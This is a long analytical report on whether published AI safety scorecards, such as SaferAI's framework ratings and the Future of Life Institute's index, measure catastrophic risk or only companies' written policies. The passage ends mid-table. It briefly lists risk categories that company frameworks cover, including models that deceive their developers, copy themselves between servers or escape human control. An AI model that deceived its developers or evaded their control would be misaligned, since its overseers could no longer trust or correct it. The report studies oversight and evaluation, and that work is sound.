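# Do AI safety scorecards measure catastrophic risk or written policy?

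## What the scorecards grade and what a valid grade would need

An AI safety scorecard is a set of grades that an outside organisation publishes on AI companies' safety. Researchers and nonprofit groups have issued at least six since late 2023. Most of the evidence behind the grades is text that the companies wrote themselves, such as safety policies, reports on individual models, blog posts and answers to questionnaires. The graders turn this material into percentages or letters, which readers can easily take as a ranking of which company is safest. Whether the grades support that reading depends on what the graders looked at and on the conditions under which a written policy lowers the chance of a disaster.

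### Catastrophic risk, safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Catastrophic risk means the probability and severity of mass-scale harm from a company's AI, given the company's safeguards, so a very capable model with strong safeguards may carry the same risk as a weak model with none. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that company policies most often name three ways a model could cause such harm: by helping someone build a biological weapon, by automating cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by speeding up AI development by doing research at the level of a human expert. Some policies also include models that copy themselves between servers or deceive their developers.

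A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that year. In a typical framework, the company names a level of dangerous capability, tests its models against it, and promises to tighten security or hold back release once a model reaches it. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight.

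Many of these documents exist because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that sixteen companies had signed them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the full text in the policy archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework should set thresholds at which the company would regard a severe risk as intolerable, explain how the company will stay below them, and say what it will do if a model exceeds them. In the extreme, signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also promise to assign internal responsibility for these commitments and to report publicly on how they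 carry them out.

That last promise has an exception. If publishing details would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, signatories may withhold them and may share them with governments instead. A company could therefore keep every Seoul commitment and still have safeguards that graders who rely on public documents never see.

### The scorecards

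Six gradings come up most often:

- Shortly before the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, a team led from Cambridge scored six companies' published policies against 42 practices recommended by the UK government. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, reported scores from 48% for Meta to 82% for Anthropic.
- SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, rates the frameworks themselves and nothing else. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave twelve companies between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic).
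- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) carries letter grades from a panel of seven experts, who look at incidents and test results as well as policies. In the July 2026 edition Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.
- AI Lab Watch is the project of Zach Stein-Perlman, who also worked on the 2023 Cambridge scoring. He evaluates what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks, and last updated the site in September 2025.
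- The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs the Seoul Tracker, which follows what signatories have done about the Seoul commitments.
- Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first issued in October 2023, covers how much developers disclose about their models, which is a narrower subject than safety.

### What makes a grade valid

Psychologists have long had to grade things they cannot see, such as anxiety or intelligence, and their theory of when to trust such a grade fits company scorecards closely. The easy case is one with an outside measure that everyone accepts, called a criterion. A researcher gives the test, collects the criterion measure for the same people, and computes the correlation. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which no criterion is fully adequate and the researcher must argue from indirect evidence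 that the score reflects the underlying quality, or construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct.

Catastrophic risk falls into the harder case because no company has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that the frameworks address, so nobody can check the grades against actual catastrophes. Even if some had, nine or twelve companies would be a tiny sample.

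Cronbach and Meehl described a kind of evidence that can partly fill the gap. Thurstone and Chave had earlier built a scale of attitudes toward the church and checked that church members scored differently from people who did not attend. The scale was meant to measure attitudes rather than attendance, but its validity would have been in serious doubt if the two groups had scored alike. Broken promises and small incidents can be used to test a safety scorecard in the same way. They are not catastrophic risk, but a grade unrelated to them would be hard to defend as a measure of it.

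The current professional definition also requires anyone who calls a scorecard valid to say what use it is valid for. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American bodies in education and psychology, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests". Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, likewise held that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and not to the test, and extended the principle to measures of institutions.

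Some theorists object that the definition mixes up two questions, what a score means and whether people should use it. Shepard (2016) defends combining them because a test is designed for a particular purpose and needs to be checked against that purpose. Her view seems more useful for scorecards, since a grade may work well for showing a company which clauses its policy lacks but be useless for showing an investor which company is more likely to cause a disaster.

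Messick described two ways a score can fail. One is construct under-representation, where the assessment leaves out important parts of what it claims to measure. The security of model weights is a clear case. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include commitments to protect weights. But the Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting them, because companies rarely disclose it, so it looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks instead. Two companies could earn the same grade while one of them left its weights easy to steal.

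The other failure is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores move for reasons unrelated to the quality being measured. It can lower a score, as when pupils who know the history but read poorly lose marks on an exam written in difficult English. Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2023, when Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took points off for its section on data audits, where the company seemed to have read the government's request as covering only user data. Points lost through that apparent misreading are little evidence of how Anthropic audited its training data.

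Irrelevant variance can also raise a score, such as when a test-taker already knows the material. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in their paper. G42 came third of the twelve companies with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind at 20% and Microsoft at 18%. The help may have improved how G42 manages risk, in which case it deserves the score, or it may only have taught G42 to write what graders reward. Readers can't tell which from the score alone.

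Messick warned that people will disagree about what counts as irrelevant, because the answer depends on the construct. Skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but relevant if the test is also meant to cover communication. The same problem arises when SaferAI scores "we may consider" below "we will". Firm wording is a large part of how far outsiders can hold a company to its policy, but it matters to catastrophic risk only so far as it changes what the company does.

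### Four links from text to risk

A grade based on documents reflects catastrophic risk only if four conditions hold, any of which can fail. The company must have written the commitment down and must carry it out, the safeguard must work, and the risk must fall by an amount that matters.

In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed script to find dangers that nobody foresaw. In SaferAI's assessment, no company, including Anthropic, scored above 10% for committing to a process that finds new kinds of risk. SaferAI leaves research papers out of its scoring because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. That rule is reasonable, but it means that a company that still does the work gets almost no credit if it has not put the work in its framework.

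xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of the gap between commitments and practice. A California law, SB 53, may narrow the gap because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

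**Working.** The third break can happen without bad faith. A company could define capability thresholds, as the rubric requires, but set them so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach them. It could hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems. Stelling and colleagues raise both possibilities and acknowledge that their method would detect neither, because it scores whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. These cases are hypothetical because showing that a safeguard fails takes internal documents or test data that outsiders seldom get.

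**Lowering the risk by an amount that matters.** The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. It explicitly leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because, Cohere argues, research into their likelihood is still immature. Every safeguard in the framework could work as intended and still leave most routes to mass-scale harm largely unchanged.

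The effects of the last three links multiply, so the same written commitment can reduce risk by very different amounts. Suppose two companies publish identical commitments, with numbers invented for illustration. At the first, the safeguard addresses 20% of the company's catastrophic risk, the company has a 70% chance of carrying out the commitment, and the safeguard removes 60% of the risk it addresses. The expected cut in total risk is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 8%. At the second, the figures are 5%, 30% and 30%, and the expected cut is under 0.5%. A grader who sees only the text would give both companies the same points, though the expected cut is nearly twenty times as large at the first.

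Even four sound links would show only how much a company's safeguards reduce risk. They leave out exposure, the opportunity for harm that the company creates. Anthropic has the top grade from both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. It also built Mythos, a system that, according to the institute, found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks for them. Cohere has the lowest SaferAI score and is absent from the institute's index, which concentrates on companies with the most capable models. The company with the lowest-graded document could well pose less catastrophic risk than the company with the highest-graded one. Neither rubric has an indicator for how dangerous a company's models would be without safeguards.

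### Two claims a grade can make

Saying that a company's documents meet a standard is different from saying that the company is less likely than its rivals to cause a catastrophe. The second claim needs all four links plus some account of exposure. Publishers differ in which claim they make, and some shift between the two.

SaferAI mostly limits its claims to the documents. Stelling and colleagues explain that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, likely describes inadequate risk management. They may overrate a company with detailed promises and poor follow-through, they add, and underrate one that does more than it publishes. They say outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also write that, "Assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", closing the gap between the median company and the best current practice could substantially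 improve safety. They do not test this assumption, but their suggestion that investors could use such assessments to judge exposure to AI-related risks depends on it.

The Cambridge-led review concluded in its title that companies "are not meeting" best practice, but its scorers judged only how clearly each company's written policy matched the government's list. A company that wrote a short reply, as Amazon did, could score poorly even if it followed the practices.

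The Future of Life Institute goes further than the other two. It aims to assess how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, and some of its evidence was not written by the companies, including benchmark results, press investigations and a record of incidents. Its summary makes unqualified claims about safety, such as that Mistral "scored dead last on safety". The limitations section is much more careful. The institute cannot verify individual company claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also reports that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the gap between leaders' reassuring public messages and their companies' behaviour makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", which weighs against any grade that relies on published promises.

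## What the rubrics ask for and how far they agree

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both publish enough detail for an outsider to see how they reached a grade, but their methods are nearly opposite. SaferAI's researchers check one document per company against a long, fixed list of criteria. The institute gives a panel of experts extensive material on each company and lets them decide what matters.

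### SaferAI's checklist

Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve companies that promised at Seoul to publish a frontier safety framework and did so. Six other signatories, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, broke the promise and published nothing. They have no score, so Cohere, which published a thin framework, ranks last.

The researchers adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and sorted them into four dimensions:

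- Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for, whether it searches for ones nobody has listed yet, and whether it traces how a danger could turn into harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurable signs would tell it that a model is nearing the limit.
- Risk treatment covers security for model weights, safeguards against misuse, measures against models that escape human control, and checks that all of these keep working.
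- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can object to them, who audits them and what the board gets to see.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, the researchers weighted each criterion by how important they judged it. They scored every criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means the framework never mentions the subject, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means an exemplary one. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers thought that distinguishing no mention from a bare mention needs more precision than distinguishing two middling answers.

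One criterion, for example, covers whether a company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75% for naming the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI got 50% because it gave a figure for misuse (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term. A second, stricter criterion requires a tolerance that combines severity with probability, and no company scored above 10% on it.

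Small changes in wording affect these scores. In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind promised that its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through adversarial testing. The next version says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI therefore lowered the company's score for monitoring safeguards, though at 75% it was still the highest of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company can loosen its public wording while its internal practice stays the same or even improves.

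The scoring was careful but had no independent check. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. The team published the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a reader who doubts one can look it up. It did not publish how often two people scoring separately would have given the same mark. The team acknowledges that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp, and an agreement rate would show how much this affects the scores.

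For its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI read everything that companies published. For the 2025 round it read only their frameworks, partly to avoid crediting work that a company had since dropped. It also wanted a fairer comparison, because large companies publish far more than small ones and would gain from the volume, and model cards vary in depth, even between two models from the same developer. The change probably made the scores fairer as a comparison of frameworks. But it excluded most of the public evidence of what companies had done, so the 2025 scores may be a weaker guide to conduct than scores based on the older approach.

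### SaferAI's results and the peer ceiling

OpenAI scored 33%, one point behind Anthropic, and G42 was a distant third. The median was 18%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and expected low scores, since nuclear and aviation companies have had decades to develop the practices on the list.

Anthropic's one-point lead over second-placed OpenAI depends on weighting the four categories equally. Anthropic's 34% is the average of 26% for identification, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance. OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%, so it leads on identifying and analysing risks, and Anthropic's overall lead comes almost entirely from governance. A reader who thinks analysing risks matters more than having a designated officer for them could reasonably put OpenAI first.

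Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing answer on every criterion. They report it as 54% in the abstract and results but 51% in the discussion. The discrepancy seems to come from risk analysis, whose ceiling they give as 39% in one place and 28% in another. Averaging each figure with the other three ceilings (75%, 54% and 47%) gives 54% and 51% respectively. The 54% figure is more likely right, because OpenAI alone scored 28% on risk analysis and other companies beat it on several criteria within that dimension, so the ceiling must be above 28%.

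Either way, the ceiling is about three times the median. Stelling and colleagues infer that low scores could reflect companies' choices about what to adopt more than the limits of what is feasible. The inference is sound for documents, since somebody has already written every clause the imaginary company would copy, but it is much weaker for safety, because the best clause may come from a company that has never had to act on it.

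The scores give some reason for that worry. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers treat as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for promising to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance grows sixfold. G42 got 90% for a management risk committee, and NVIDIA got 75% for risk culture, partly for promising regular safety drills. The leading developers may have something to learn from these companies. But Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies away from the frontier can promise more because they feel less pressure to carry out what they write. They suggest that further work could compare the strength of commitments with documented practice.

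Amazon's score on security measures raises the same doubt. Amazon came first with 74%, against 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI, because its framework has nearly three pages on security and names particular encryption standards. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and may well protect model weights better than its rivals. But SaferAI scored the written description, so a company with equal security and a one-page summary would have scored lower. Meta scored 10%, and xAI, which mentioned only "appropriate information security standards", scored 0%, though it presumably has some information security.

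SaferAI's researchers concede these limits but think the scores are still useful. They chose practices they believe companies should document publicly. On that view, a company with good security and a thin framework has still failed to let outsiders hold it to account. That is a fair defence of the rating as a measure of accountability.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the fourth edition of its index and still the latest, according to the institute's home page. Staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and sent it to seven reviewers, mostly professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance.

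Each reviewer reads the evidence for the domains that match his or her expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points), rather than scoring the 37 indicators separately. The indicators have no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer can treat a lawsuit as decisive while another ignores it. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade. Because it keeps individual grades confidential, readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. They also cannot trace a grade back to the evidence that produced it, which they can do with SaferAI.

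Letter grades also make small changes look large. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+. The Summer 2026 edition gave it 2.28, a C, because the boundary between the two grades is 2.3. (The Summer 2026 results table lists a C, but the paragraph above it lists a C+.) Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer, either of which could easily account for a change of 0.03.

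The mix of evidence behind the grade matters more for this report's question. The 37 indicators fall roughly into three groups. The first is written text, which includes anything a company has published, pledged or signed. The second is disclosed conduct, which includes actions such as testing a model that outsiders mostly know about because the company reported them. The third is measured outcomes, where an outsider tested the model or the public record shows that something went wrong.

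| Domain | Indicators | Written text | Disclosed conduct | Measured outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 16 | 5 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The indicator on reporting serious incidents to governments covers both written commitments and track records, and the table counts it as conduct. A company's legal structure counts as text, although a charter that binds the board constrains a company more than a blog post does. Reclassifying such items would change the text and conduct counts by two or three but would hardly change the number of measured outcomes, all of which fall under Current Harms.

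The overall grade averages domains, not indicators, so those five outcomes can never make up more than a sixth of it. If every reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, which they need not do, measured outcomes would supply about 9% of the grade, written text about 47% and disclosed conduct about 44%. The index therefore rests on much more than policy documents and goes well beyond SaferAI's rating in this respect. But most of the additional evidence is companies' own accounts of what they did.

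Four of the five measured outcomes are benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that outside researchers put to the models. They test, for example, whether models refuse harmful requests and stay honest under pressure. One reviewer considered passing them only "basic functionality", and the institute treats the results as a minimum standard. The fifth outcome is the record of major safety incidents and how companies responded to them.

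Current Harms can still change the order of companies. xAI got an F in that domain, while Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-. By calculation from the published scores, the three are about level on the other five domains, but xAI finished more than 0.2 points behind both in the overall ranking. The top three companies would keep their order without the domain.

Companies also gain some credit from signatures alone. The Information Sharing domain has indicators for signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another indicator covers whether the company filled in the institute's own survey. Four of the nine companies have no safety framework, but the institute reports that their scores in the Safety Frameworks domain rose a little because they had signed relevant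 commitments. One reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- in that domain, with some credit for having dedicated safety teams, while xAI, which has published a framework, got a D.

Signing a pledge may have some value, since critics can quote it later, but it is also about the easiest way for a company to improve its grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) listed ways for companies to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". The first suggestion for Anthropic was to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had. That would help outsiders judge the policy, but publication alone would not give Anthropic employees any new protection.

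Neither scorecard measures some of the things that matter most to catastrophic risk, including the security of model weights and safety culture. The institute concedes it may undervalue safety culture because it has nothing to measure. Internal use of models is nearly as hard to assess. Only OpenAI told the institute how external testing relates to internal use, and it disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers could take that into account, but they had no comparable information about the other eight companies, any of which might have done the same or worse.

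### A rubric for whether a framework would work

In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a rubric that comes closer to assessing risk. They wanted graders to judge whether a framework would keep risk at an acceptable level if the company followed it, whether the company would follow it, and whether outsiders could check. They divided these questions into seven criteria, such as credibility and robustness, each graded from A to F. They did not apply the rubric to any company, but suggested that others could do so through surveys, audits, or rounds of anonymous expert judgement in which the experts revise their answers after seeing one another's.

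These questions are harder to score than SaferAI's because the answers aren't in the document. OpenAI's framework sets up a Safety Advisory Group to review evidence on dangerous capabilities and make recommendations to the company's leaders. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having such a committee and 50% for the committee's power to challenge management, since the framework also lets leaders make decisions without it. A grader can find both facts in the framework. To judge whether the company would follow the framework, a grader would have to estimate how often the leaders would overrule the group when a rival was about to release a better model. The institute's reviewers thought the problem serious enough to recommend abolishing the power to overrule.

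Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as robustness leave open what a company would have to do to satisfy them. They have a point, because two graders who agree on every fact could still give the same framework a B and a D for robustness. A checklist is easier to apply consistently, but that is because it assesses the framework's text instead of the risk. The GovAI rubric assesses risk, which is the better question, but a grade based on public documents would partly be a forecast of how the company behaves under pressure.

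SaferAI's researchers expect that a framework with a high score on their 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics like GovAI's. Nobody seems to have tested this. Without any inside information, a panel that hadn't seen SaferAI's scores could grade the same twelve frameworks on GovAI's seven criteria and compare the two rankings. A weak match would suggest that SaferAI's checklist misses much of what experts consider when they judge whether a framework would work. If the rankings matched closely, that would give some support to using the checklist, which takes less work, but it wouldn't show whether the scores track actual risk.

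### How far the rankings match

SaferAI rated twelve companies and the institute rated nine, but only five appear on both lists. The comparison below uses SaferAI's published scores and the institute's two most recent editions.

| Company | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Institute, Winter 2025 | Rank of five | Institute, Summer 2026 | Rank of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 2.67 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
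| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.31 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 1.10 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 2.08 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 1.17 | 4 | 0.65 | 5 |

A rank correlation reduces such a comparison to one number, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. With five companies, n(n² − 1) is 120.

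For Summer 2026, Meta and Google DeepMind each differ by one place and the other three match. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For Winter 2025, Meta differs by two places, and Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by one. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

Both numbers could be high by chance, because five companies can be ranked in only 120 ways. Of those 120 orders, 14 match SaferAI's ranking at least as well as the Winter 2025 index does, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time. Only 5 match it at least as well as the Summer 2026 index does, or about 4%. The rise from 0.7 to 0.9 came from Meta and xAI changing places in the institute's ranking.

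The middle of SaferAI's ranking is just as sensitive to small changes. Meta's four dimension scores average 21.25% and Google DeepMind's 20.5%. If SaferAI had given risk treatment a third of the total instead of a quarter, and split the rest evenly among the other three dimensions, Google DeepMind would have ranked above Meta and the correlation with the Summer 2026 index would have been 1. The published figures are too inconsistent to support so small a difference. Stelling and colleagues put xAI's governance score at 16% in one table and 19% in their discussion, and G42's at 38% and 42%.

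Both graders put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of the five companies on both lists. This doesn't show whether the two methods would agree about companies in general, because most of the companies are on only one list. For example, SaferAI ranked G42 third, based on a framework that SaferAI helped to write. The institute's index doesn't include G42, so it can't confirm or contradict that ranking.

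The two scorecards aren't independent either. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the institute adopted SaferAI's indicators and drew on the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings, which SaferAI supplied. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, but from material that SaferAI had helped select and arrange under its own headings. If SaferAI had overlooked a weakness in Anthropic's framework, the reviewers might well have overlooked it too, which would have raised the correlation. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for part of its Existential Safety domain.

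The two scorecards also assessed Anthropic's policy at different dates, which could raise or lower the correlation. SaferAI graded version 2.2, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that dropped its promise to pause on its own, and the institute's panel saw the new version. The panel sharply criticised the change but still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework, a B-.

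### Where the disagreement comes from

The graders disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, but the institute rates Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind also scored higher on AI Lab Watch, with 20% to Meta's 5%. They attribute the difference to what each scorecard covers. AI Lab Watch and the institute count safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does well. SaferAI counts only the framework, where Meta made firmer commitments on threat modeling and on monitoring models after release. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the assessments complement one another and do not conflict.

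Investors have faced a larger version of this problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon studied six ESG rating agencies in a paper of 2022 and found that the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They then worked out why. They sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories, which let them split the disagreement into three sources:

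- Scope, where one agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- Measurement, where two agencies rate the same thing with different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover, for instance, and another by the number of court cases.
- Weight, where the agencies agree on what to count and how to measure it but differ on how much it matters.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between the ratings, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, so the ratings differed more in how they measured the same subjects than in which subjects they covered. An investor can deal with a difference in scope by choosing the rating that covers the subjects they care about. But when two agencies assess labour practices and reach different answers, at least one of them is a poor guide to labour practices, and the investor may not know which.

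All three sources of disagreement appear in the AI scorecards. They differ in scope because the institute considers incidents and military contracts and SaferAI doesn't. They differ in weights because SaferAI's are fixed and public, whereas each of the institute's reviewers uses private ones. On measurement, the explanation that Stelling and colleagues give looks incomplete. In the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators and covered the same subject, so scope should hardly matter. The panel still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, the reverse of SaferAI's order. One reason may be that the panel credited Google DeepMind for tying its security measures to levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, and marked Meta down on chemical and biological risks. Another may be that companies had revised their frameworks between the two assessments. The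 gap is also small in both rankings, so it is weak evidence.

Nobody could currently repeat the ESG calculation for AI companies. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon had data on hundreds of firms that all six agencies had rated, including scores on individual indicators. SaferAI publishes its individual scores, but the institute's reviewers grade only whole domains. If the institute had two or three reviewers score each framework indicator separately and published the results without their names, readers could at least see which clauses reviewers interpret differently.

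The ESG study also found that an agency that liked a company overall tended to score it well in each category, which the economists called a rater effect. Anthropic leads five of the institute's six domains. It may be better than its rivals in all five, or reviewers who think well of its research may have given it the benefit of the doubt on governance. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the individual grades are confidential.

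Even if the two scorecards agreed perfectly across fifty companies, and neither had seen the other's evidence, that would show only that both measured the same thing reliably, not that they measured risk. Two graders who both rewarded clear and detailed policies would agree closely even if the companies with the clearest policies had the weakest safeguards. Agreement would be better evidence that the scorecards measure risk if the second ranking used evidence unaffected by the first grader's mistakes, such as security inspections by people with access to the companies' systems. SaferAI and the institute both depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish, so any error in that material will probably appear in both grades.

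## When disclosure is counted as safety

If a company doesn't disclose a good safeguard, both graders would make the same error and give it no more credit than a company without one. The score therefore partly measures how much a company discloses. How much this weakens it as a measure of safety depends on how often companies don't disclose safety measures they take, and on whether openness itself makes a company safer.

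### What a zero means

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models by attacking them, protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what their models can and cannot do.

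Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the sixteen companies had kept these promises. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They searched material the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, model cards and safety policies, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 75.6% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

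The sixteen companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI first at 83% and Apple last at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven got zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public document that met their criteria. The company may have done nothing, or it may have acted without publishing anything. The search may also have missed a document, since companies often take documents down or put them where they are hard to find on their websites. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on them.

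Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but defend their method as fair because companies "themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". That is a good reason to use the scores to press companies for more disclosure, but it also means the scores can't show which companies protect their weights. Yet the abstract describes the results on weight security as "systemically poor performance", which is a claim about conduct. The evidence supports the narrower claim that eleven companies published too little to show they had kept the promise.

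Some of the zeros probably don't reflect missing safeguards. Salesforce got a zero for detecting insider threats, such as employees who might steal model weights. It sells insider-threat detection to its customers, but the researchers found no clear sign that it applies this to its own AI systems. Nvidia lost points for the same reason. Both companies may well use what they sell, but the researchers could not award points without evidence. Anthropic got the insider-threat point because its published policy mentions an insider-threat programme. It missed the point for limiting access to weights because the policy describes access controls without saying that they cover the weights.

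Meta and Stability AI scored zero, but weight security matters less for them than for Anthropic or OpenAI. Both have released the weights of their main models for anyone to download, which leaves little to steal, though a thief could still do damage before a release.

Companies that make no audio or image models automatically received full marks on four indicators about marking AI-generated content, because the commitment did not apply to them. The average score on that commitment was 92% across all companies and 84% among the eight that make such models. Nvidia's overall score of 50% includes those four points. Without the four indicators, it would have 11 points out of 26, or 42%.

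The same rule explains why the paper gives two averages for weight security. The average in the abstract is 17%, with eleven zeros, one of them for the software company Palantir. In the results tables, the average is 23%, with ten zeros, because Palantir is scored at 100% for not being known to develop frontier models. That gives it the best weight-security score of the sixteen.

### How much silence tells a grader

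Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 companies have a programme to protect their model weights, that only 12 of them disclose it, and that no company claims a programme it lacks. Of the 88 companies that disclose nothing, 48 have a programme, or about 55%. Finding no disclosure should therefore lower a grader's estimate that a company has a programme only from 60% to about 55%, but a yes-or-no rubric gives the company zero.

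More generally, let b be the share of companies that have the safeguard and d the share of those that disclose it. The probability that a silent company has the safeguard is b(1 − d) / (1 − bd). If b is 0.6 and d is 0.2, that is 0.48 / 0.88, or about 55%. If d rises to 0.9, it is 0.06 / 0.46, or about 13%. Silence is strong evidence of a missing safeguard only when nearly every company that has the safeguard discloses it.

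Disclosure is more informative than silence here. It raises the estimated probability that a company has a programme from 60% to 100%, or to about 86% if two of the 40 companies without a programme falsely claim one. A rubric that scores disclosure as 1 and silence as 0 does not reflect this difference in how informative they are.

Treating a company as safe if it has the programme and unsafe if it doesn't gives four cases:

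| | Open | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 12 companies. They score high, correctly. | 48 companies. They score low, wrongly. |
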